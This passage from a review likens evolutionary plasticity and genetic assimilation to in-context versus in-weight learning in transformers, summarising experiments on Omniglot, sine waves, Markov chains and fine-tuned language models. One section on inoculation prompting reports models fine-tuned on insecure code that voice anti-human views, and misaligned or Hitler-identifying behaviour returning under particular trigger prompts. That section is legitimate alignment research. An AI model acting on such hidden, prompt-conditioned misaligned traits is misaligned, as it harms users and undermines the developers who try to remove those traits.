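Average final fitness was 0.471 with learning and 0.485 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Learning seemed to affect how much the runs varied. Runs with learning were more alike at first, but from generation 34 they differed more than runs without it. By the end, their variance in move agreement, one component of fitness, was 2.36 times as high, but this estimate is uncertain because its 95% interval, 0.78 to 6.35, includes 1 (no difference).

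Resendez Prado also reports partial assimilation in one evolved controller. Against the weakest opponent, it scored 41% with learning and 25% without, counting each draw as half a win. Even without learning, its move agreement was 44%, compared with 22.5% for the chess program alone. But populations that never learned reached 42% on average, so this level of innate skill doesn't require learning. A second controller scored lower with learning than without. Resendez Prado doesn't claim to have fully demonstrated the Baldwin effect, which would require tracking assimilation over hundreds of generations. One way would be to switch learning off at intervals and see whether the controllers' performance drops less as the generations pass.

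### Networks with evolved and learned parts

Researchers can also decide in advance which parts of a network evolve and which learn. In *Evolving Self-Taught Neural Networks*, Le (2019) gave simulated foragers an action module that chose their movements and a teaching module that supplied targets for the action module to learn from. Evolution alone set the teaching module's weights, so it provided something like an innate goal that the forager learned to pursue. The action module's starting weights also evolved, but offspring did not inherit what it learned during life. Foragers that combined evolution with self-teaching were better at finding food than those that used only one.

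In *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) divided networks by layer instead. Thousands of simulated cells, each with its own network, competed for space on a grid. Ge and Cheng compared three regimes in a small network and a larger one, running each combination three times for 50,000 generations. They then saved one network from each run and had the saved networks compete without further learning or mutation.

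| How the layers changed | Training fitness, small network | Rank in competition, small network | Rank in competition, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution in all layers | 149,957 | 1 | 3 |
| Evolution in the first layer, learning in the rest | 335,371 | 2 | 2 |
| Learning in all layers | 299,081 | 3 | 1 |

High fitness in training therefore didn't predict success in competition, and the order of the regimes reversed with network size. The rankings are uncertain, since only 4 of the 15 pairings between combinations gave the same result in all three sets of runs. A separate test of recovery after 97% of the cells died didn't distinguish the regimes either, because none of its 54 trials reached the required population.

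Ge and Cheng say explicitly that prescribing which layers evolve and which learn does not demonstrate the Baldwin effect. Because they chose the split themselves, it couldn't show evolution making a learned behavior innate. In the mixed regime, offspring also inherited an average of their parents' learned weights in some layers, which is closer to Lamarckian inheritance. The saved networks no longer learned, so the competition couldn't test whether learning helped them adapt to an opponent. Ge and Cheng think a proper test would vary which layers learn and when, or let the timing evolve, and would let the networks keep learning while they compete.

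## When does a transformer store a task in its weights, and when does it read it from context?

A transformer tends to store a task in its weights if the task stays the same throughout training. It tends to read the task from context if the task keeps changing and each prompt reliably shows the current task. When either strategy would work, the one that takes less training usually appears first. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) tested these ideas in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* by varying the conditions biologists use to explain plasticity.

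### The mapping

| Evolution | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights |
| Cues during one lifetime | Prompt |
| Phenotype | Output |
| Generations | Training steps |
| Plasticity | In-context learning |
| Genetic assimilation | A shift from context to weights during training |

Ku and colleagues compare a transformer with fixed weights, which gives different outputs for different prompts, to the water flea *Daphnia*, which grows a helmet and a tail spine only if it detects chemicals from predators.

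Weights correspond only loosely to innate behavior, and context to learned behavior, because the weights also hold the ability to learn in context. Training has to build the machinery that compares a new question with the examples in the prompt, much as an animal's genes build the brain that learns. The more useful distinction is between weights that hold an answer and weights that hold a method for finding the answer in the prompt.

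A training step also differs from a biological generation. Each step in these experiments used 128 prompts, so it resembles 128 genetically identical animals with different experiences, with no genetic variation for selection to act on. Ku and colleagues claim only that evolution and training share the problem of how to use information that stays valid for different lengths of time.

### Varying the task and the cues

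Ku and colleagues varied environmental stability, which is how much the task stays the same from one training step to the next, and cue reliability, which is how well a single prompt indicates the task.

Their first task resembles Fernando and colleagues' sine-wave problem, except that the ten known points are in the prompt and the network must predict the wave's height at one other point. Adding noise to the ten heights makes the cues less reliable. Between steps, the wave's amplitude and position change by the rule

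new value = s × old value + (1 − s) × random draw,

where s is the stability. If s is 0, every step has an unrelated wave, and if s is 1, the wave never changes.

The second task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each character has a hidden label, 0 or 1, which applies to every prompt in the same training step. Each prompt shows two labeled images and a third for the network to label. One of the first two shows the same character as the third, so the network can either copy that label or recall the character's label from its weights. Ku and colleagues made the cues less reliable by mislabeling some images in the prompts. They made the environment less stable by letting each hidden label flip between steps with some probability. Stability is 1 minus twice that probability.

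They trained four-layer transformers for 50,000 steps under 264 combinations of stability and reliability. They then tested which strategy each network used by giving it prompts that contradicted the current training task. The score was the network's error against the weights' answer, divided by the sum of that error and its error against the prompt's answer. A score of 1 means the network relied entirely on context, and 0 means it relied entirely on its weights. Scores near 0.5 are harder to interpret, because a network that has learned neither strategy is equally far from both answers.

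In both tasks, greater stability made networks rely less on context. (One heading in the paper states the reverse, but the text and results support this.) Networks relied almost entirely on their weights when the wave was almost constant, and strongly on context when it changed quickly and the ten points were accurate. In the character task, reliance on context depended mainly on cue reliability whenever stability was below about 0.95, and it dropped sharply only as the labels became almost permanent.

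With 1,623 characters and 128 prompts per step, a given character is the one to label only about once in 13 steps, which may help explain why the drop came so late. The table describes an ideal memory that always recalls which label was correct the last time a character came up.

| Stability | Average steps between label changes | Times a character comes up between changes | Accuracy of an ideal memory |
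|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 1.6 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 3 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 200 | 16 | 94% |
| 0.999 | 2,000 | 158 | 99% |

Copying from prompts whose labels are right 95% of the time beats even this memory until stability reaches about 0.99, and real weights need more than one example to store a label. As in biology when plasticity carries no penalty, following the cue is better if the cue is right more often than the stored response.

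The effect of stability is harder to isolate in the sine task. Each new wave is a weighted average of earlier random draws, so greater stability also makes the waves more alike. At a stability of 0.8, amplitudes and positions vary a third as much as at 0, and a single fixed wave accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the correct answers. Networks may therefore have relied on their weights partly because the waves were similar, not only because they changed slowly.

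### Perfect cues in a stable environment

When the labels in the prompts were always right, networks continued to rely strongly on context even if the characters' labels never changed. This departs from the expectation that an ability to learn disappears in a stable environment if it has drawbacks. Ku and colleagues suggest that using context may have almost no drawbacks for a transformer, or that learning to store 1,623 labels in its weights may be too hard.

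The result agrees with Mayley's simulation, in which learned traits became innate only if learning reduced fitness. Training in the character task rewards only a correct final answer, so storing labels in the weights doesn't help a network that already copies the correct one every time. Storing them can help only if some prompts contain errors.

### Which strategy comes first

The strategies also appeared in a different order in each task. In the character task with permanent labels, networks relied on context early in training and gradually shifted to their weights. In the sine task with a stability of 0.8, they relied on their weights first and learned to use context later, especially if the cues were reliable.

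Ku and colleagues explain the order by the total loss (training error) that a network accumulates while learning each strategy. For example, a network that guesses between two labels has a loss of 0.69 at each step. If it guesses for 1,000 steps and then always answers correctly, its total loss is 690. A second network that guesses for 10,000 steps first has a total loss of 6,900, although both end up equally accurate.

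Networks were trained on tasks that changed completely at every step but came with perfect cues, to measure how hard it was to learn to use context. Other training runs used tasks that never changed and cues that were useless or very noisy, to measure how hard it was to store the task in weights. Using context was easier for characters, because the network only has to match two images, while storage requires learning 1,623 separate labels. Storage was easier for sine waves, because the network only has to learn one fixed wave, while fitting a new wave to ten points requires something like a regression algorithm inside the network. In both tasks, the easier strategy appeared first.

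Two tasks are not much evidence, so Ku and colleagues also directly varied how hard the task was to store in weights, and found that this changed which strategy came first. They reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, with a stability of 0.999 and prompt labels that were right 95% of the time. On average, it takes about 13,000 questions for all 1,623 characters to appear at least once, but only about 520 for all 100. Networks trained on the full set relied on context throughout, while those trained on 100 characters relied on their weights first, with scores below 0.2, and switched to context later.

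The later switch is harder to explain, because accuracy alone should favor the weights. With 100 characters, an ideal memory would be right more than 99.9% of the time, while the cues are right 95% of the time. The cause may be the training schedule, which makes each weight update smaller as training goes on. The weights may therefore keep up with label changes early in training but fall behind later. If so, the final strategy depends on how fast the weights can still change as well as on the environment.

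### Properties of the training data

Earlier work had identified several of these influences without comparing them to biology. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, also used Omniglot, but each prompt had eight labeled images and, in most experiments, the labels never changed. They tested whether the model used context by giving it new characters with randomly assigned labels. They tested whether it had stored labels in its weights by giving it familiar characters that did not appear among the eight examples.

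Networks learned more from context, and stored less, when more of the training prompts were "bursty", meaning that the character to be labeled appeared three times among the eight examples. Burstiness makes useful cues more common. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 also shifted networks toward context, as expected if storage gets harder with more characters. Networks also used context more when each character had several possible labels and the prompt showed which one applied, which makes a stored label less reliable. Greater variation among images of the same character also favored context, because it hampered storage more than it hampered learning from context.

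In these experiments all characters were equally common, and no network was good at both strategies. Networks could use both when character frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1, so that the second most common character appeared half as often as the first and the third a third as often. With 1,600 characters, the ten most common account for 37% of all appearances. Networks stored the common characters but never memorized the rare ones, and they could still learn new characters from context. Word frequencies in many languages follow roughly the same law, which may help explain why language models have both abilities.

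Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, turned this into a theory in which the choice can differ from one input to the next. Their model contains a memory g, which uses only the question, and a context predictor h, which averages the labels in the prompt and gives more weight to similar examples. Its output is

f = αg + (1 − α)h,

where training sets α separately for each input according to which predictor has had the lower loss. The memory's loss falls as the number of training examples N of that input grows. With C possible labels, the excess over the lowest achievable loss is at most about (C − 1)/2 × ln N/N. The context predictor's loss can't fall below a floor that depends on how many labels in the prompt are wrong for the question.

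One of their examples has ten labels, and the correct label is almost certain. If one of eight labels in the prompt is wrong, their formulas put the context predictor's loss between about 0.03 and 0.14, depending on how well it picks out the relevant examples. Ignoring smaller terms, the memory's loss falls to 0.14 after about 180 examples of the same input and to 0.03 after about 2,000. The model should therefore use context for inputs it has rarely encountered in training and memory for common ones.

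Small transformers behaved much as the theory predicts. Bryan Chan and colleagues trained them on five common and five rare classes, with one labeled example in each prompt. As the training set grew, the networks stopped using context for the common classes first, so for a while they used memory for some classes and context for others. With 95 rare classes instead of five, context use lasted longer. With much noisier inputs, context use persisted because memory never became accurate enough.

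### Storing a set of tasks

A network can also combine the two, storing many tasks in its weights and using the prompt to work out which one applies. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies this in three settings. In the simplest, each training sequence lists the colors of balls drawn from one of D urns, each with its own mix of colors. A memorizing network stores all D mixes and uses the sequence to identify the urn. A generalizing network estimates the mix from the sequence, so it also works for new urns.

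Wurgaft and colleagues predict a network's behavior as a weighted average of the two strategies. After N training steps, the log odds in favor of memorizing are

η = γN^(1 − α) × ΔL − ΔK.

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorizing strategy's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is how much more complex that strategy is. They estimate each strategy's complexity by compressing a program for it along with its data, then raising the compressed size to a power β. They fit only α, β and γ to the networks' outputs.

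Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the simpler, generalizing strategy wins. Later the loss term catches up. Setting η to zero gives the time at which memorizing takes over:

N* = (ΔK/(γΔL))^(1/(1 − α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling ΔK would quadruple this time. Adding urns increases ΔK and reduces ΔL, so the time grows faster than the number of urns. If there are so many urns that the two strategies make almost the same predictions, a network may never switch.

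The formula predicted outputs closely throughout training, with an average R² of 0.97 in a regression task. Networks with wider layers memorized more and had a smaller fitted penalty for complexity. Ku and colleagues argue that this approach does not easily explain how strategies change during training, but the formula predicts when the change happens. The two explanations are similar in that both weigh a strategy's final accuracy against a second quantity, which is total loss in one and program length in the other.

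### Speed and capacity

Which strategy a network uses could depend on how quickly it learns each one or how much of its capacity each one takes up. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found that each factor matters at a different point. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one.

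Gibson and colleagues traced two circuits, or groups of connected components, inside the networks. The generalizing circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and averages what came next. The memorizing circuit condenses the sequence into a vector that identifies the chain, then retrieves the chain's stored probabilities. When they replaced this vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network made predictions for that other chain.

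Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them without first learning the general method, while those trained on more learned the general method first and memorized the chains later. Gibson and colleagues estimate, based on how long the general phase lasted, that a network trained on more than about 7,000 chains would never memorize them.

The first threshold depended on how quickly the network learned the memorizing and generalizing circuits. At 94 chains, some networks memorized and others generalized, though they differed only in their random starting weights. Slowing the learning of the generalizing circuit roughly doubled the threshold without changing the data or what the network could represent. Telling the network which chain it was seeing sped up memorizing and raised the threshold about tenfold. The second threshold seems to depend on capacity, mainly on how many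 chains the later part of the memorizing circuit can tell apart and decode.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derived how the data affect the speed of learning to use context. In their simplified two-layer model, the circuit that stores common associations forms first. It already answers many questions correctly, so those questions no longer help to train the context circuit. This multiplies the context circuit's gradient by

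f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v,

where f_r is the share of questions about rare words and f_v is the share of questions about common words in which the usual association is wrong. If both are 10%, the gradient falls to 19% of its previous value. If the relevant pair of words appears b times in a long prompt, the gradient is about b times as large. The formulas therefore give a reason why rare items, changing meanings and burstiness all favor context. Memory has an easy start in this model because a single adjustment strengthens every stored association at once, whereas Ku and colleagues' networks had to learn 1,623 unrelated labels.

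A transformer's design also affects whether it stores a task in its weights or reads it from context. In experiments on Omniglot, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that transformers with 12 layers used context better and stored labels less well than those with four (*Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, 2026). Enlarging the part that processes each image improved storage and almost eliminated context use. When they redesigned the network to process the examples and the question separately, it became good at both. The conflict between the two strategies therefore comes partly from the network using the same internal space for both, not from the data alone.

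### Evidence from language models

Language models provide good evidence that useful context during training makes a model rely more on context. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question followed eight documents, of which none, four or all were from the question's field.

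Models whose training documents were more relevant did better when the test documents supported the right answer. They did worse without documents, and misleading documents harmed them more. This held across model sizes and fields. All the prompts had the same number of documents, so their relevance explains the difference.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models with 20 to 750 million parameters from scratch on long books. Accuracy on questions without supporting text peaked when training passages were about 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and declined with longer passages. This is weaker evidence, because passage length affects more than the amount of relevant information. In a test with much smaller networks, adding examples to the training prompts made the networks more dependent on examples for simple operations on bits and strings, but not for arithmetic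 on remainders. The added examples reduced the average gradient size only in the tasks where dependence grew. Uzunoglu and colleagues infer that context offered an easier solution in those tasks, which fits the explanation based on how hard each solution is to learn.

Storing facts can also make a language model less responsive to its prompt. Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion parameters, on eight facts about where people live, such as that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. Before fine-tuning, if the prompt said that Kaitlyn lived in an invented city, the model always named that city. Afterward, it sometimes named the memorized city instead. Even when it followed the prompt, the memorized answer had become more likely. The test covered only eight deliberately memorized facts, but the result matches their theory's prediction.

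*Contrast Matters* (2026) reports other fine-tuning experiments, in which the similarity between the prompt's examples and its question affected whether a model learned to use its weights, to learn from the examples or merely to copy their labels. This suggests that a relevant cue alone doesn't guarantee real learning from context. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that about a third of 17 language models tended to copy a nearby example even when the rest of the prompt implied a different answer. Fine-tuning on exercises that define terms and then use them made models more accurate when a prompt gave familiar labels new meanings. This resembles the earlier finding that changing labels lead models to rely on context.

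Tests of trained models show how they handle conflicts between their weights and the context, but not why training stored a particular fact. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that language models often ignore context that contradicts what they learned in training. According to *Task Matters* (2025), such conflicts substantially harm performance on tasks that require a lot of knowledge but have little effect on those that require little. Models also don't seem to have fixed components for each source. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research in which components that favored the prompt and components that favored memory switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

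None of these language-model experiments varied how long a task stayed the same while holding the quality of the cues constant. The evidence for the separate effect of stability, the reversal in the order of the two strategies, and the thresholds of 94 and 7,000 chains all comes from small transformers trained on artificial tasks. The thresholds also depend on network size, so we can't use them to predict how many tasks a large language model would memorize.

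## Does learning in context help the weights to learn, or spare them the need?

Learning in context seems mostly to remove the need to store an answer in the weights. Researchers don't yet know whether it also helps a network store one sooner. In the most closely studied case, they found the reverse: a strategy that relied partly on memory made in-context learning easier to acquire.

One hypothesis, scaffolding, is that early in-context learning speeds up later storage in the weights, much as learning sped up evolution in Hinton and Nowlan's model. Ku and colleagues raise this possibility for complex tasks and leave it to future research. Another hypothesis, hiding, is that a prompt that already supplies the right answer leaves little error for training to correct, so the weights learn less. This would be the counterpart of Mayley's hiding effect. Both hypotheses could be true of the same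 network, just as learning can speed up evolution on one part of a fitness landscape and slow it down on another.

### How context changes the gradient

Hiding follows from how language models measure error. A network gives every possible answer a score, and the probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the right answer. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh state in *Softmax > Linear* (2025) that the gradient of this loss with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. For the right answer this is p − 1, so training pushes its score up with a strength of 1 − p.

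Now suppose the right answer's score is w + c, where w comes from what the weights have stored about the question and c comes from the prompt. The push on w is still 1 − p, whether w or c made p large. If the weights alone give the right answer a probability of 0.1, the push is 0.9. If a helpful prompt raises the probability to 0.95, the push falls to 0.05, one-eighteenth as strong.

The delay in storage is even longer, because the push keeps shrinking as w grows. Suppose c and the scores of the wrong answers stay fixed, and training continues until the weights alone would give the right answer a probability of 0.5. This takes about 50 times as long with the helpful prompt as without it. But storage never stops, because p never reaches 1. In Keesing and Stork's experiment, by contrast, selection stopped once every network had learned all five letters.

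If 5% of prompts point firmly to a wrong answer, the push on each of them is close to 1, so together they contribute about as much to storage as the other 95%.

If training rewards the network for producing the right answer instead of supplying that answer, the average push on the answer's score becomes p(1 − p). The factor of p appears because the network learns only when it is rewarded.

| Probability of the right answer | Push if training supplies the answer | Push if training only rewards it |
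|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

When training supplies only rewards, a prompt that raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.001 to 0.95 makes the gradient on the weights about 48 times larger. This is much closer to Hinton and Nowlan's model, in which learning finds a solution that selection could not otherwise favor. When training supplies the answer, in-context learning doesn't need to find it, so if it helps the weights learn, it must do so in some other way, such as through parts of the network that in-context and in-weights learning share.

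All of this assumes that the contributions of the weights and the prompt add. Musat and colleagues partially support this assumption with their finding that the learned weights in their two-layer transformer were approximately a sum of four components, three of which served in-context learning and one of which retrieved stored associations. But the scores don't necessarily add just because the weights do. If what a network has stored also changes how it processes the prompt, the gradient contains further terms, which could strengthen or weaken storage.

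### In-context learning that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that networks that can solve their training task from context often stop doing so as training continues. If hiding were the only effect, we would expect them to continue. The researchers trained 12-layer transformers on 1,600 Omniglot characters with permanent labels. They used the bursty prompts of Chan, Santoro and colleagues, which always include a labeled example of the character the network must identify, so a network could either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights.

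The networks' accuracy at reading new, random labels from the prompt rose and then declined over as many as 50 million training steps, a pattern called transience. Meanwhile, the networks slowly got better at recalling labels, and the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments had missed transience in this setting because they ended after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning had peaked.

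Singh and colleagues suggest that memory eventually replaces learning in context because attention, the operation that compares the question with the examples, never matches them perfectly, and the small remaining error favors stored labels. This fits the calculation above, since even a weak push toward memorizing can lead a network to store a great deal over millions of steps.

They also found signs that the two strategies compete for space. Wider networks kept in-context learning longer, while extra layers made no consistent difference. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline, but then the networks stored little. The penalty helped when it applied to the layers that process images or to the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located stored facts, but not when it applied only to the attention layers.

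Ku and colleagues compare the transience of in-context learning to genetic assimilation. The order of events is similar, but that doesn't show that in-context learning helped the weights to learn. Memory might have developed just as fast, or faster, without it.

Competition between circuits may not be necessary for transience either. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports transience in models with fixed features, which can't develop circuits. Its theory predicts the effect without being fitted to training runs. Transience alone therefore isn't evidence that circuits compete, though they may still do so in real transformers.

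### A hybrid strategy with shared parts

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) looks inside a smaller network to see what replaces in-context learning. The network had two attention layers and learned 12,800 characters. Each prompt showed two labeled images, one of which had the same character as the image the network had to label.

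In its final strategy, the network had stored which label belonged to each character, but it could use that knowledge only if the label appeared in the prompt. When the right label was missing, the network did barely better than chance. When the label was there but paired with the wrong image, the network still chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. In biological terms this looks like partial assimilation, because the network no longer needed the correct pairing but still needed the label.

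The hybrid strategy and in-context learning coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and they used the same second layer. In both, the second layer finds a label in the prompt and copies it to the output. For in-context learning, the first layer links each label to the image before it, so the second layer can find the label that follows a matching image. For the hybrid strategy, the first layer processes each label by itself, and the second layer finds the one that the network associates with the character.

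Singh and colleagues tested this by transplanting layers between networks at different stages of training.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Give earlier versions of the network the final second layer | Almost no change in behavior, except at the very start of training |
| Give later versions of the network an earlier first layer | Behavior stays as it was at the earlier stage |
| Train a new network on data that only in-context learning can solve | Little progress for a long time |
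| Do the same with the final second layer already in place | Fast learning |
| Do the same with a second layer from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy | Learning only if that network had seen about 10 million to 32 million sequences |
| Train a network only on the hybrid strategy, then on ordinary data | In-context learning appears briefly after a short first stage and never after a long one |

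In-context learning therefore emerged more easily when another strategy also worked. The slower hybrid strategy built a second layer that in-context learning could use, as long as that layer had not become too specialized. Scaffolding predicts the reverse, that in-context learning helps the weights to learn. The result is more like evolution building a brain that can learn than like learning guiding evolution.

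The experiments don't rule out help in the expected direction, because a shared part could benefit both strategies. Singh and colleagues summarize the interaction in a small mathematical model, which trains four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, to minimize

(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖².

The starred lists are the targets. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the next, so a strategy works only if all three of its parts are right. In-context learning uses a, b and c, and the hybrid strategy uses d, b and c. The constant μ makes in-context learning slightly worse in the long run, and α penalizes the network for keeping both a and d. The list d has 160 numbers and the others have 20, which makes the hybrid strategy slower to learn. When μ and α are both 0.1, in-context learning appears first and then fades, as it does in the real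 network.

This formula allows both scaffolding and hiding. In-context learning helps the hybrid strategy by training b and c early, because training can improve d only once b and c are partly right. But it also slows the hybrid strategy, because the gradient that improves d is multiplied by the remaining error of in-context learning plus μ. If that error falls from 1 to 0, the multiplier falls from 1.1 to 0.1, an elevenfold slowdown. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by holding a at zero and timing how long d takes to learn. In both the formula and the real network, the hybrid strategy got slightly worse just as in-context learning was nearly complete, which is some evidence of interference.

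In the model, in-context learning lasts if μ is zero, because it is then as good as the hybrid strategy in the long run and faster to learn. To achieve this in a real network, the researchers made the relevant image in the prompt identical to the one in the question, instead of a different drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one. This agrees with the calculation for hiding, since an exact match leaves very little error for storage to remove.

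### Networks that reuse their layers

How a network is built can also shift the balance. Kapl, Maile and colleagues compared an ordinary 12-layer transformer with two alternatives in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026). A "grown" network starts with four layers and duplicates layers during training until it has 12. A "looped" network passes its input through the same four layers three times.

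On Omniglot with permanent labels, in-context learning declined less in the grown and looped networks than in the ordinary one, but the grown and looped networks were worse at recalling labels. When the labels changed in every prompt, which made memorizing them useless, the grown and looped networks learned to use context earlier than the ordinary one. All the networks eventually reached almost 100% accuracy on that task.

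The networks that used context better therefore stored labels less well in their weights, as hiding predicts, but there are other explanations. The looped network has only a third as many separate layers in which to store labels. The grown network ended up much like an ordinary four-layer network, which also learned to use context early, so a shallow start may matter more than the later copying. A cleaner test of hiding would vary how useful the context is without changing the network.

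The language models in the same study had a similar pattern. Kapl and colleagues trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens, with an ordinary model of about 3 billion parameters as the reference. The grown and looped models were worse than the ordinary one at predicting the first few tokens of a text, where there is little context, but improved more as the text went on. The grown model overtook the ordinary one after about 1,000 tokens. The looped model, which had fewer parameters, never matched it.

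### Fine-tuning with similar examples

*Contrast Matters*, first released in April 2026, did vary how useful the context was. The researchers fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation and other tasks, with up to five solved examples in each prompt. They chose the examples at random in one version and used those most similar to the target in another.

Models trained with similar examples learned the least in their weights. They generally translated worse than the others when no similar example was available, and they were more likely to copy from an example whether or not it was relevant. Models trained with random examples instead became steadily worse at learning from context, and even a very similar example then helped them less than it helped models fine-tuned without any examples.

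Hiding predicts this result, because a similar example already supplies much of the answer. But the measure of storage compares a model's output after random examples with its output after none, so a low score can also mean that irrelevant examples distract the model. Uzunoglu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their models without any documents, and found the same kind of loss in models that had trained with relevant documents.

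Both abilities were preserved by a mixture of prompts, some with only random examples, some with similar ones, and some with one similar example among random ones. Keesing and Stork had a comparable result when they varied how much training each network received. Occasional prompts with only random examples may work like their short training periods, by exposing what the weights still lack. This parallel is an inference, since the researchers in the prompt study attribute the benefit to the contrast between relevant and irrelevant examples.

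### Inoculation prompting

Some developers may want to use hiding deliberately, because fine-tuning often teaches a model an unwanted trait along with a useful one. In 2025 two teams independently tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for the unwanted trait. When users later prompt the model without that request, it shows the trait less often than it would after ordinary training.

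Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English, often still in capitals. Models trained to write insecure code can start to express anti-human views on unrelated subjects. When their training prompts included "You are a malicious, evil assistant", they still learned to write insecure code but rarely expressed such views.

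The instruction has to produce the trait, or at least describe it. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention faulty code had no effect. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. An equivalent instruction about Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the model and so reduces the pressure to change its general behavior. This is close to saying that the push, 1 − p, weakens as p rises.

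Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put a similar idea into a formula. Let T\* be the level of a trait in the training data and T_s the level that the instruction already produces before training. After training, the trait's level without the instruction changes by

k(T\* − T_s),

where k measures how well the change carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose the training answers score 90 out of 100 for brevity, the untrained model scores 10, and k is 1. Ordinary training raises the model's score by 80 points. If an instruction to be brief already produces a score of 80, training raises it by only 10, so the model scores 20 when nobody asks for brevity.

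In 32 comparisons using GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1. Wichers and colleagues compared different instructions in five cases. In four of them, the instructions that produced more of the trait before training tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The pattern didn't hold in the fifth case because the model didn't follow the instructions.

Inoculation can also block traits that developers want. When the training answers were both empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness during training prevented the model from learning either trait. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the instruction had already made the model's answers somewhat more empathetic.

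Hiding alone would mean that the weights store little of the unwanted trait. Later tests show that they do store some of it, tied to particular contexts:

- In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, compared with 11% for models without inoculation, but some harmless-looking instructions raised the rate considerably. With one inoculation prompt, models that had learned to identify as Hitler never did so under ordinary conditions, yet did so 90% of the time when they saw that prompt again.
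- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as part of the inoculation. Prompts that mentioned quarantine, which resembled the training prompts, raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51. Such prompts had this effect only on models that had gone through fine-tuning.
- *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a trait returned more strongly when a prompt put the model in an internal state like the one it had been in during training. This predicted the return better than similar wording did, though the evidence is only a correlation, from two behaviors in one family of models.

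A variant called stratified inoculation may reduce the problem. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), it led to less of the unwanted trait than standard inoculation in all 36 comparisons where the prompts did not ask for the trait, and the difference was statistically clear in 33 of them.

So inoculation seems to make a trait weaker by default while strengthening the link between certain prompts and that trait. Similarly, selecting only among heated flies would not have ended the need for heat in Waddington's flies. If the instruction is always present during training, there is little pressure on the model to develop the trait without it. Neither team explains its results this way, so the comparison with evolution is again an inference. The comparison is also limited, because Wichers and colleagues saw early signs that inoculation becomes less effective with longer training.

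### How to test scaffolding

A direct test would control whether a network learns in context early in training, then measure how quickly it stores answers in its weights. The networks could train on Omniglot and share a fixed image processor, so that none gains an advantage by learning to process images better. Different groups of networks would begin with different kinds of training.

| Group | Examples in the prompt | Labels |
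|---|---|---|
| Context only | Helpful | Change in every prompt |
| Context and storage | Helpful | Permanent |
| Storage only | Useless | Permanent |
| Neither | Useless | Change in every prompt |

In a second phase, all the groups would learn the same permanent labels with useless examples in the context, so they could succeed only by storing the labels in their weights. If the context-only group learned them faster than the group that had practiced neither strategy, early in-context learning would have helped. The researchers could then repeat the second phase after disabling the attention heads responsible for in-context learning. If the advantage disappeared, it must have depended on those heads rather than on a general benefit of earlier training.

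Comparing the other two groups would measure hiding. If helpful examples reduce the pressure to store labels, the context-and-storage group should have stored fewer labels than the storage-only group by the end of the first phase.

Running the experiment with rewards in place of correct answers would also be worthwhile. A network that guesses among 1,600 labels is right once in 1,600 tries, so the average push toward the right answer is about 0.0006. For a network that can copy the label from its prompt 95% of the time, the push is 0.0475, or 76 times as strong. The context-and-storage group should therefore store labels much faster at first. Its advantage should shrink, and may reverse, once the other networks can recall enough labels to earn rewards without copying.

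## Is search followed by distillation an engineered Baldwin effect?

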